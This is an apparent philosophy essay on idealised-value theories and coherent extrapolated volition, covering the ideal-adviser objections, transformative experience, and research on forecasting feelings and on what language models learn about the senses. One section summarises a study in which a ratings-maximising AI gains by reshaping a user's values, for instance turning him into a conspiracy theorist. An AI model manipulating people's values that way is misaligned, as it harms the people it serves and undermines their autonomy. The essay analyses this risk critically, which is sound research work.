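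Someone also has to choose what idealisation should involve before anyone presents any facts. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several things philosophers might mean by it, including vivid acquaintance with the facts, negotiation between representatives of different perspectives, and the removal of attitudes that the person doesn't endorse. Two advisers might learn the same facts in the same way and still disagree because one had also lost the attitudes that Ruth dislikes in herself.

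### Better off dead

Sobel worried that an adviser might come to think too little of the person she advises, an objection that Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 set out in a forum post comparing CEV with ideal-adviser theories. Having known a far richer existence, the adviser may conclude that the actual person is so limited that they would be better off dead. This is a problem even if death is sometimes best for someone, because she may be judging the person's life by how far it falls short of her own. People might react similarly to the prospect of living with severe brain damage after an accident, and their horror at what they would lose may make them poor judges of what that life would be worth.

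Railton's framing of the adviser's task may make this worse. An adviser with unlimited powers of thought who imagines himself in the actual person's position has to imagine losing nearly all of those powers. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think the objection also applies to personal CEV, since a person's extrapolated wishes might endorse killing the person as they are now.

One commenter on the post replied that the adviser would want to raise the person to her own level instead. If someone could create the adviser from Ruth, they could repeat the process on Ruth herself. This doesn't help a theory of well-being, because its adviser is only hypothetical. The theory must still determine whether Ruth's ordinary life is worth living when no such improvement is available. The reply is more plausible for an advanced AI, although an AI that could predict what an improved Ruth would want might not be able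 to improve her safely.

The adviser's bias also remains if she recommends improvement. Suppose the improvement might kill Ruth, and that death scores 0 and the improved life 100. An adviser who scores Ruth's present life at 60 would accept a risk of death of up to 40 per cent. An adviser who scores it at 1, because it seems so poor beside her own, would accept up to 99 per cent. Both recommend improvement, but the second adviser's low opinion of ordinary life could easily get Ruth killed. And if the improvement replaced Ruth's concerns with the adviser's, Ruth might reasonably regard it as being replaced herself.

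Another commenter, who calls himself Eliezer and is evidently Yudkowsky, traces the adviser's verdict to the way people evaluate gains and losses. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, people judge outcomes relative to their current position and typically feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. He points out that experimenters can exploit this to make people's preferences circular. Any procedure that works out a person's volition must already turn these judgements into consistent evaluations of outcomes. If the procedure also gives the resulting volition an accurate model of the actual person, the volition will no longer treat that person's life as a huge loss, and will correctly predict that the person would experience improvements as joyful gains.

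However, loss aversion can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the adviser's life scores 100, Ruth's 60 and death 0, and that losses count double. Moving from the adviser's life to Ruth's counts as −80, but moving to death counts as −200, so the adviser would still rather Ruth lived. To prefer death, she must treat Ruth's life as a loss and death as no loss, perhaps because the dead don't miss anything. This is a recognisable way to think about life after a brain injury, but it is inconsistent, so a good procedure could remove it.

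A consistent adviser could still have a low opinion of Ruth's life. If the adviser has come to care only about discoveries Ruth could never understand, she may give Ruth's contentment no weight, even though she knows exactly how content Ruth is and isn't measuring a loss. People who write instructions for their own care in case of dementia face a similar question when they think a contented life without their memories would be worthless. The procedure could protect Ruth by giving weight to how she responds to her own life. It would then need a way to weigh her responses against the adviser's, and the adviser's greater experience wouldn't settle how much weight each deserves.

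## When an experience changes what someone wants, has the person learned something?

Suppose an adviser has lived both as a farmer and as a nurse, and now wants Ruth to become a nurse. The adviser may have learned something about nursing that Ruth would want to know, or may have come to care about different things. In the second case, Rosati's doubts about the adviser's authority apply. An extrapolation that aims to serve Ruth's own values has to tell these cases apart, which is difficult because the same experience often brings both knowledge and new values.

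### One choice, two explanations

Decision theorists represent a person's beliefs as probabilities and their values as utilities, which measure how much the person wants each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose staying on the farm is worth 50 to Ruth. Nursing would be worth 80 if the work were varied and 20 if it were mostly routine. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it is varied, so the expected utility of nursing is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35, and she stays. After a month of helping on a hospital ward, she wants to be a nurse. She may have learned that the work is more varied than she thought. If she now puts the chance at 75%, nursing is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. Or she may have learned nothing about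 how varied the work is, but come to value routine care more. If mostly routine nursing is now worth 60 to her, nursing is worth 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60, which is also 65.

She makes the same choice in both stories, though in one she learned something that changed her probabilities and in the other her utilities changed. An observer could try to tell which story is true by asking what odds she would accept on a bet that the work is varied. This is harder if she learned how it feels to care for patients, because nobody else can settle a bet about that feeling, and the feeling may itself depend on what she values.

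A change in values can also be redescribed as a kind of learning. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses two ways to do this. One is to say that the underlying desire stayed the same. Someone who wants lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate ice cream on Friday may have wanted a pleasant taste all week. Economists including Gary Becker have explained even addiction and the effects of advertising this way, without supposing that people's basic tastes change. Pettigrew accepts the explanation for food. His brother once joked that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because his underlying desire is to enjoy his dinner.

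Pettigrew thinks that when someone changes career, the most natural candidate for the value that stays the same is getting whatever one prefers at the time. He objects that someone who valued only this would have to accept any change to their values, however radical, if it left them better satisfied.

The other redescription treats people's values as opinions about what is objectively valuable. On this view, if Ruth comes to value routine care, she has become more confident that it is worthwhile. Every change in values is then a change in belief, though not necessarily a correction. A defender of a full-information theory can't use this redescription, because on that theory what is good for Ruth isn't an independent fact that she could have opinions about.

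Even when people repeat a simple choice within days, it can be hard to tell why their answers change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They gave eight facts about each patient, such as the number of dependent children and the years of life the transplant would add. Participants made 60 of these choices per session and could complete up to five sessions, with up to three days between them. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed 404 who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

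On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then trained AI models to predict the answers. One type of personalised model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were relatively unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were relatively stable on both.

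Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that came from reflection, but the answers could look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why people changed, and also need to collect people's reasons.

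We can't infer from these results how often moral values change, since the 6–20% includes careless answers. The study also asked laypeople about hypothetical cases and gave them no new experience of kidney disease. It matters for CEV because an AI could have a long record of someone's choices and still be unable to determine whether the latest ones reflect learning, new values or noise. The AI would need a further rule to decide which changes to carry into the extrapolation.

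### The addict's approval

Any such rule has to handle Yudkowsky's heroin example. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he doesn't want an extrapolation of his wishes to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. The addict's approval is an effect of addiction, and an AI can know about it without sharing it.

The addict does know things that other people don't, such as what the high and the craving are like. An extrapolation might need this knowledge, but it must use it without adopting the desire that the drug gave him.

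Yudkowsky suggests judging the experiences a person might have by their present values, including their values about whether to satisfy desires they don't yet have. A boy who finds kissing disgusting may already want his teenage self to enjoy himself, so kissing later can be good by his present values. But most people don't want to acquire a craving for heroin so that they can satisfy it.

This rule gives the right answer about heroin because most people have already made up their minds about addiction. It is less helpful when experience might correct someone's present values. Ruth may now believe that any happiness she found outside her church would be worthless. An extrapolation that uses her present values will predict that she would be happy as a nurse but give that happiness no weight. Her belief might be right, but she might also hold it only because she has never known anyone who left.

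The rule could instead depend on what caused the change, but it would then have to specify which causes are legitimate. Heroin produces craving whether or not it is worth wanting, while Ruth might come to value nursing because she saw how much it helped people. But parents' feelings for a new baby depend partly on hormones, and few people conclude that parental love is like an addiction. Defining legitimate causes as the ones that lead to good values wouldn't help, because the procedure is meant to find out which values are good.

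Asking people afterwards whether they are glad doesn't show whether they have learned something either. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, judge a nudge by whether the person later approves of it. In a paper on nudging, Pettigrew reports L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that if a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge only because of that change.

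### Choosing to become a parent

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. The vampires you consult love their lives and tell you to accept, but becoming vampires may have twisted their desires, so you can't easily tell how far to trust their advice. Her real-life example is having a first child. Parents often say that it changed them in ways they couldn't have foreseen and that they are glad it did.

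Paul calls an experience transformative only if it teaches someone what they could not have known beforehand and changes what they care about most. The two are often connected. Once someone knows what being a parent is like, they can discover more about it, and these discoveries may change their core preferences. If so, an extrapolation may be unable to give people the knowledge without changing their values.

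Suppose a couple are able to have a child and want to decide whether to have one by comparing what life would be like with and without the child. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) explains why Paul thinks this fails. To work out the expected utility of having a child, the couple would have to assign a value to life as parents. Paul thinks they can't do this because they can't imagine that life, though Kind and others think they could imagine it. Even if the couple could assign a value, they would still have to decide whether to use their present preferences or the ones they would have as parents.

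In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) concludes that people who reject parenthood because of how they imagine it choose no more rationally than people who have a child for the same reason.

Villiger reports that defenders of standard decision theory reply that people should choose by their current preferences and treat what they don't know about parenthood as ordinary uncertainty. This makes a rational choice possible, but it gives the values they would hold as parents no authority of their own. That may be reasonable for a couple deciding whether to have a child, but it is less satisfactory for an idealised-reflection target, which is meant to allow for the possibility that people's current values are mistaken.

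Paul proposes that the couple should decide by asking whether they want to discover what being parents is like, however it turns out. Villiger lists three common objections. First, if the unknown quality of life as a parent could outweigh everything else, it could outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value lies in how the experience feels, the couple can't know it in advance, and if it lies elsewhere, Paul needs to explain why it should count for more than the other considerations she sets aside. Third, discovery doesn't help people choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a monastery.

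*Choosing to be changed*, which gives the example of Julia, the doctor considering work in Syria, adds that an appeal to discovery alone leaves out people's commitments and moral reasons. This omission is serious because taking heroin would also reveal something new, and under a rule that counted only discovery, there would be no reason to refuse it.

### When either choice leads to regret

The later self may not always deserve the final say on a choice. New parents are often glad of their choice, but some choices leave people wishing they had chosen differently whatever they do. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist describes someone who would develop very high standards for marriage if they married, and would then prefer to be single. If they stayed single, they would keep more relaxed standards and prefer to be married.

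| What the person does | Their rating of marriage | Their rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| Marries | −2 | 0 |
| Stays single | 8 | 6 |

If the extrapolation defers to the later self, it will always recommend whatever the person did not do. Bykvist also shows that two plausible principles about preferences can contradict each other. Suppose the married person rates marriage 0 and single life −2, while the single person's ratings stay the same. This person prefers marriage whichever life they live, so marriage seems better for them. But they would feel indifferent about marriage while married, and positive about single life while single. If a life is good for someone if and only if they feel positive about it while living it, single life is good for them and marriage is not, so marriage can't be better.

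The contradiction depends only on the order of each self's ratings and whether they are positive, not on comparing one self's 8 with another's 0. This is Bykvist's reason for denying that preferences between two lives determine which life is better.

He also argues that more information may not remove the conflict, because both possible selves could know all about each other and still disagree. Someone who wants to marry only if they would still want it afterwards should lose interest on learning that they wouldn't. But many ideals don't come with this condition. A person who wants to be honest doesn't want it any less on learning that they may become dishonest and stop caring.

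Pettigrew has a similar case that makes it harder to say who knows better. Cheragh has been planning a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. The change seems like learning, since writers do learn to recognise bad writing, but it may be only a change in taste. An extrapolation can't settle which it is by calling the new standards "higher".

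### Weighing present and later selves

Pettigrew suggests treating a person as a group of selves with different values. The value of a choice is a weighted average of what it is worth to the selves who would live through it. Suppose childlessness is worth 60 to every self who remains childless, and parenthood is worth 40 to the present self and 80 to the later parent. If the present self has weight w and the later self has weight 1 − w, parenthood is worth 40w + 80(1 − w), which is more than 60 only when w is below 0.5. The later parent's opinion of childlessness doesn't count, because a person who remains childless never becomes that parent.

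These numbers are comparable only if a utility of 80 means the same for both selves. Pettigrew points out that utilities can be measured on different scales, so averaging them without a common one would be like averaging Celsius with Fahrenheit. If the parent's 80 corresponds to 65 on the present self's scale, parenthood has the higher average utility only when w is below 0.2.

The difference between learning and value change affects the result even more. If the present self rates parenthood at 40 only because they are wrong about what it would be like, the AI should correct that rating before applying any weights. The table shows the result when some of the rise from 40 to 80 comes from learning and the rest from new values.

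| Part of the rise due to learning | Corrected rating by the present self | When parenthood wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | w below 0.5 |
| 10 points | 50 | w below about 0.67 |
| 20 points | 60 | w below 1 |
| All 40 points | 80 | Whatever w is |

An AI that mistook the whole change for learning would recommend parenthood without having to decide how much the present self's values matter.

We could set w by counting years. If the present self gets one year and the parent forty, w is 1/41, and parenthood wins easily. But suppose that becoming addicted to heroin is worth 0 to the present self, that the addict would rate it at 200, and that life without heroin is worth 60 throughout. Parenthood wins only if w is below 0.5, but heroin wins whenever w is below 0.7, so we can't choose parenthood and reject heroin using the same weight. The addict must get less weight than the parent, and the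 number of years each of them lives doesn't explain why.

Giving all the weight to current values (w = 1) would protect people from heroin, but it would also mean they could never have reason to choose a life that only their later values would favour. Pettigrew wants people to be able to escape their current values, but recognises that it would be odd to value something and still be happy to give it up for any change that left one more satisfied.

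The weights could instead depend on which values the person would like to have. Someone who hopes to become a loving parent could give a high weight to their future self as a parent and almost none to their future self as a heroin addict. This fits the part of CEV about being more the people we wished we were, and it explains why parenthood and heroin should be treated differently. But Pettigrew raises two problems with relying on such wishes. They can change along with a person's other values, so someone who becomes a parent may then wish to be a different sort of person. It also isn't obvious why these wishes should override the person's actual preferences. Someone who watches reality television but wishes they preferred Virginia Woolf could change their viewing habits, or they could decide the wish is snobbish and drop it.

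Another option is to give less weight to later selves who have less in common with the present one, an idea that draws on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. The addict might then get little weight, but so might any later self whom experience had changed a great deal, and those selves may know the most about what the present self is missing.

Even with the weights settled, the answer can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, if "being Sophie's parent" counts as a single outcome, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. If the calculation distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, and the parent's preferences change with the evidence about which she is, adopting scores 0 when all the selves have equal weight. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any past,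 present or possible future self cares about. An AI following this advice would have to know what matters to selves who don't yet exist.

### When the AI can change people's values

An AI that gives weight to later selves also has a reason to produce selves that are easy to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in a mathematical model where people's ratings of an AI's actions can change, sometimes because of those actions. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. After three times, his ratings total +100, so an AI that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives each time will convert him.

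Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for an AI and find a fault in each.

| What the AI aims for | Main fault |
|---|---|
| High ratings at each moment from the person as they are then | It can be worth making people easier to please |
| High ratings from the person as they are at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| High ratings from the person as they were at the start | Early values can become locked in, and the later person may be miserable |
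| High ratings from the selves the person would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people's values improve beyond that |
| High ratings at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't alter how the person changes | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| High ratings right now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and may still influence people, for example with clickbait |
| High ratings from one "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it may change the person into someone who disagrees |
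| Only what every possible self likes at least as much as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

The last aim would stop an AI from encouraging the couple to have a child, because their present selves would object. This seems sensible if they can decide later, but if they soon won't be able to have children, doing nothing may mean they never do.

These results come from small invented examples, which show that each aim can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. They also don't rule out a better aim that nobody has thought of. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

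Carroll and colleagues' model also doesn't separate learning from value change. It combines beliefs, preferences and emotions into one mental state that determines how the person rates things. They point out that the AI's influence can seem desirable in a different example with the same mathematics. Suppose the AI persuades Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and later loves. Many people would approve of the piano and object to the conspiracy theories, even though the numbers are the same in both cases. Part of the reason is that the conspiracy theories are false, which the numbers don't represent.

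Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as an aim that relies on one correct version of the person. A defender can reply that programmers don't choose this version, because CEV is defined by what people would want after reflection. Another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, shows what that reflection would have to settle. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but once he became one, he would hate it. An extrapolated Derek would know this in advance. He might conclude that poetry is not worth the misery, or that his later self would have lost sight of what matters, and knowing how he would feel doesn't determine which conclusion he should draw.

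## How well can reports and predictions replace experience?

To extrapolate Derek's wishes, an AI would first have to find out that he will hate being a poet. It could ask him to imagine the life, ask working poets how they feel about theirs, or predict his reaction from what he has written and said. If one of these methods is reliable enough, an adviser may not need to live Derek's life as a poet, and the report model may be more defensible than Sobel thought. Psychologists have measured how well the first two methods work for fairly small events. The third depends on how much a computer model can learn about experience from words, which researchers have tested on colours, sounds and tastes.

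### Guessing one's own future feelings

An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how they will feel. Over many years of research, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people tend to make the same mistakes in these forecasts. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, people overestimate how happy they will be after winning a prize, starting a relationship or taking revenge. They also overestimate how much a bad test result, a disability or a stalled career will upset them. They focus on the wrong parts of the event and expect their feelings to last longer than they do. Someone who pictures life in a wheelchair, for instance, may think about stairs and forget the hours they would spend reading, eating or talking to friends.

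Philosophers in the tradition from Sidgwick to Lewis relied on people imagining what an option would be like, and these results show that ordinary imagination does this badly. Having had a similar experience isn't enough to prevent the mistakes, since most students have been disappointed by an exam before. One reason is that people misremember how they felt.

Kind hoped that people could train their imaginations, but a research grant summary on Grantome, a grant database, describes attempts to improve forecasts by improving imagination as disappointing. Some failed, and others worked only in limited circumstances. This counts against asking Derek to imagine being a poet and acting on his answer. It doesn't refute Lewis's theory, because that theory idealises the imagination too.

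### Asking a stranger

Gilbert suggested asking someone who has already had an experience instead of trying to imagine it. He, Wilson and two other psychologists tested this method in two experiments, reported in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009).

In the first, female students went on five-minute speed dates with one of eight men, and each woman predicted how much she would enjoy hers. Some saw the man's photograph and personal profile before predicting. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then received the other kind of information too, so they all had the same information before the date. National Geographic counts 33 women, while the paper's abstract gives 25, presumably because one woman per man supplied the report that the others used. On average, predictions based on a stranger's report missed the women's later ratings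 by about half as much as those based on a profile.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they belonged to. Half of them read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being assigned to each one. The other half predicted how they would feel about being assigned to the least flattering type, knowing only how one other student had felt about it. The researchers then assigned everyone to that type. Prediction errors were 63% smaller among students who had relied on another student's reaction than among those who had read the descriptions.

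Participants didn't expect this. In the first experiment, 75% of the women thought the profile would have predicted the date they had just been on better than a stranger's report, and 84% thought it would do so for a future date. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) reports that both groups said they would strongly prefer the profile and photograph next time. If people distrust strangers' reports this much, they may also be reluctant to listen to an adviser who relies on them. But this distrust could be a mistake that more information would correct, and an extrapolated person would presumably know about Gilbert's experiments.

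The experiments compared reports with descriptions that gave very little information. A photograph and a short profile reveal little about what five minutes with someone will be like, so a fuller description might have predicted a woman's feelings better than the stranger's rating did. The first experiment may also have exaggerated the accuracy of reports. Every woman learned the stranger's rating before her date, and if hearing that someone else liked a man makes women like him more, the report partly caused the feelings it predicted.

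Gilbert attributes the success of reports to how alike people are. Nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and people tend to live near and befriend others who share their tastes. This makes strangers a good source of information about cruises and speed dates, but they would be a worse source about whether to enter a monastery, because people may react very differently to the same silence.

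Reports about whole lives also rely on old memories. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) includes Gilbert's warning that the other person's experience must be recent, because people are poor at remembering how happy they were. A passenger who has just left a cruise ship can describe the whole trip while it is recent, but nobody can do that for forty years of nursing. An AI could instead collect reports from nurses at every stage of their careers, but the longest-serving nurses would be those who had chosen not to quit, so their reports might be a poor guide to how Ruth would feel after forty years.

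### Whose reports apply to this person?

Suppose an AI finds 1,000 people who left communities like Ruth's at eighteen, and 700 of them are glad they did. It might conclude that Ruth has a 70% chance of being glad if she leaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that figures like this often don't give people knowledge of their own chances.

In the encyclopedia's example, half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous. A pregnant woman can't know from this that she will find it miraculous, but it seems she can know that she has a 50% chance. Now suppose that only 10% of those who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the pain, call childbirth miraculous. If she is going to decline one, the 50% figure doesn't apply to her. If she hasn't decided, she can't rule out being in that group, so she doesn't know that her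 chance is 50%. Moss calls such a group an alternative reference class.

A woman can find out whether she will have an epidural, but it may be much harder to find out which trait separates people who love being parents from people who regret it. Some may discover that they have the trait only after having a child. This argument doesn't depend on the disputed claim that only experience can teach what something is like. Even if Mary could work out what red looks like without leaving her black-and-white room, prospective parents might still not know whether they resemble the people who love being parents or the people who regret it.

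However, people can choose sensibly without knowing the exact chances. Suppose one woman in five declines an epidural, and 10% of those women find childbirth miraculous. For the overall figure to be 50%, 60% of the others must find it miraculous (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50). A woman who thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline can estimate her own chance at 35%, halfway between 10% and 60%. Moss's argument may show that this estimate isn't knowledge, but it is a better basis for planning than 50%. A procedure for extrapolating wishes could use such estimates, as long as its builders didn't claim that its results always amounted to knowledge of what was good for someone.

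Finding the right estimate for Ruth is harder, because most people who leave an Amish community want to leave and Ruth may not. The AI could look only at people who had been as content as she is, and then only at those with a similar faith, family and temperament. Each restriction makes the group more like Ruth but smaller. If 20 of the 1,000 people meet these conditions and 9 of them are glad they left, the resulting estimate of 45% is more relevant to Ruth but much less certain. If the AI includes only people who resemble Ruth in every way that might matter, it may find nobody.

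### Reasoning from similar experiences

When nobody has had exactly the same experience, people can reason from similar ones. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) built a mathematical model of how someone might decide whether to try an unfamiliar yellow fruit that looks like a grape. The model arranges foods in a tree that branches from food to fruit, then to grapes, then to particular fruits. Foods on the same branch often differ in colour but tend to share a shape and a taste. Someone who has eaten green grapes and green broccoli can therefore infer that the yellow fruit will taste like a green grape, despite its different colour, and that they will like it about as much.

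Durian, a fruit with a notorious smell, may not fit into any category of food a person has eaten. They could still decide to try it because they enjoy novelty, or because they have liked other strange foods. Zimmerman and Ullman admit that their model would struggle with a choice such as exchanging one of the senses for a new one, where the person has little relevant experience.

The model shows that people can choose unfamiliar things for good reasons, but not how often such reasoning gives the right answer. Such reasoning also depends on putting the new thing on the right branch. If the yellow fruit is a poisonous berry, knowing about grapes will mislead people about it. This is much like Moss's problem of finding the right group.

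Zimmerman and Ullman represent a taste as five yes-or-no answers about whether it is sweet, sour, salty, bitter or umami. Those answers, combined with a record of what a person has liked before, could be enough to recommend a fruit, even though they give only a rough idea of how it tastes.

### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth are the nearest real counterparts to Mary, since they have heard a great deal about colour but never seen any. John Locke thought they could learn to call marigolds yellow without understanding colour, and might even take "yellow" to mean a texture. Psychologists have since found that blind people understand much more, for example that red is more like orange than like blue.

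In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35 people. In one task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how closely the blind and sighted groups' piles matched. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, giving higher scores when people used fewer words and agreed on them more.

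| What participants sorted by | How easy it was to put into words | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The blind and sighted groups agreed least about animals' colour. Colour is the easiest feature to describe, so they should have agreed most about it if blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, and pigs with flamingos as pink ones, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude that the blind participants inferred what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, a bat is a flying mammal, so it probably has fur and wings. This kind of inference works less well for colour, since close relatives such as polar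 bears and grizzly bears can be different colours.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, also found that blind people could explain objects' colours well even when they didn't know what the colours were. They were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups thought two bananas more likely to match in colour than two cars. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said they are black to absorb heat.

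An adviser who relied on reports could make a similar mistake. She might infer that monks are lonely because they spend much of the day in silence, which is reasonable but may be false. Better reports would correct her, just as one sentence would correct someone about polar bears. The mistake is therefore a problem for an AI with incomplete reports, but not for the ideal adviser in the report model, who has complete ones.

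Other studies have found gaps that an extra sentence might not fill. In *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) examined how 30 people blind from birth or early life described things in words and gestures. Their knowledge had a great deal in common with sighted people's but differed in the fine detail, especially for animals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups, so their knowledge didn't affect their judgements in the usual way. Likewise, an adviser might know that life on the farm is calm without giving that calm the importance it would have for someone who had felt it.

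People can also learn from others which reactions go with an experience they have never had. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this condition link colours to emotions much as other people do.

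These results support the report model because they show how much ordinary language conveys about people's reactions. But they are also a reason to be careful with reports. Someone who links red with anger may be repeating an association they have learned, not describing how red makes them feel. A poet who tells Derek that writing is agony but worth it might also be repeating what poets usually say.

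### What language models learn about the senses

Language models learn from far more text than any person could read, so testing them is another way to see how much words convey about experience. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Griffiths (2023) had OpenAI's GPT models rate how similar pairs of stimuli are. The ratings covered pitch, loudness, colours, consonants, taste and timbre (the quality that makes a violin sound different from a trumpet). In all six areas, the models' ratings correlated with people's. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel, in which orange lies between red and yellow, and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart are close together.

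The models' ratings matched people's even for pitch and consonants, where the data were new and the models could not have memorised them from their training text. Griffiths treats the results as a lower bound on how much information language contains about perception, since a better model might extract more.

Kind thought that Mary might work out what red looks like if colour experiences had enough structure. The models' success shows that text contains a good deal of this structure, but people might still be unable to work out the experience from it. If two people's colour experiences were swapped with all the similarities preserved, they would give identical ratings but have different colour experiences. Knowing how similar colours are to one another may therefore not be enough to know what any of them is like.

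*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) tested models on a different task, rating how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each of the senses. Thunder, for instance, should score highly for hearing. The study compared four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) with human raters, using a measure on which 0 means an identical pattern of ratings. All except GPT-3.5 scored below 0.1, and larger models came closer to the human ratings than smaller ones. But every model differed from the human raters more than the raters differed from one another. All four models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

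On this task, GPT-4's ratings matched people's more closely than GPT-4o's did, even though OpenAI designed GPT-4o to handle text, images and sound together. This doesn't show that images are useless, because the two models also differ in other ways. A better test would compare the ratings of two models trained identically, except that one also learned from images.

These studies tested whether models can reproduce typical human judgements. For personal CEV, an AI would have to predict one person's reactions, and average judgements may be a poor guide to the choices people find hardest. Keswani and colleagues' personalised models already performed poorly for people whose answers about who should receive a kidney shifted within days. Becoming a parent or joining a monastery could change someone's answers far more.

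Researchers could test this kind of prediction directly by having a model predict how particular people will feel one year and ten years after their first child is born. They could compare its errors with those of the parents' own forecasts and of a simple rule that predicts the average parent's rating for everyone. If the model did no better than the simple rule, prospective parents could learn as much from a survey. If it did much better, an adviser might be able to rely on it for experiences that many people have already had. The test would reveal less about entirely new kinds of life, because there would be no ratings to check the predictions against.

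### Ratings from people who have adapted

In all these tests, researchers count a prediction of someone's feelings as accurate if it matches the rating the person gives later. This standard is reasonable for a five-minute date but less clearly so for an illness or a career, because people have years to adapt before anyone asks how they feel.

Health economists face this problem when they compare treatments for different conditions, because they need to know how good or bad it is to live with each one. They usually rate this on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. One method is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. Suppose healthy people say six years would be as good as ten on dialysis, but dialysis patients say eight. Healthy people then value life on dialysis at 0.6, and patients value it at 0.8. These numbers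 are invented, but patients do often rate their own conditions as less bad than healthy people expect.

Patients know what dialysis is like, which is a reason to use their rating, but doing so lowers the measured value of a cure. Suppose a cure gives someone ten years of full health instead of ten years on dialysis. The cure is worth four years of full health by the healthy people's rating, but only two by the patients' rating.

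Some of the difference probably comes from the forecasting errors described above. Healthy people may picture the needles and the hours attached to a machine, and forget the rest of the week. If that is the whole explanation, the patients' rating corrects a mistake. But the patients may also have stopped caring about travel, which dialysis makes difficult, and come to care more about their gardens. Or they may now use the scale differently, so that "a good week" means good compared with other patients at the clinic. All three explanations could produce the same 0.8, so a model that predicted it perfectly wouldn't show which was correct.

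Reports from people who have recovered are of limited help. Someone who has had a successful kidney transplant has lived both with and without dialysis, much like an adviser in the experiential model. But their memory of dialysis may be unreliable, and they may have adapted to good health and lost some of the attitudes that made dialysis bearable.

Adaptation isn't a good reason to dismiss what patients and disabled people say about their lives, because healthy people's ratings can be distorted too. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that society readily offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration", but not that of someone thriving in an unusual body. This may affect both what healthy people imagine when they rate a disability and how disabled people describe themselves. An AI that learned from both groups' reports would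 learn these assumptions along with the facts.

### Would perfect predictions be enough?

Suppose an AI could predict exactly how Derek would rate any life after living it, and it predicted 20 out of 100 for his life as a poet and 70 for his life as a teacher. If Derek wanted only to be content, these predictions would be enough for the AI to advise him. But given his ambition, he might reasonably reply that he had not asked for the life he would rate highest.

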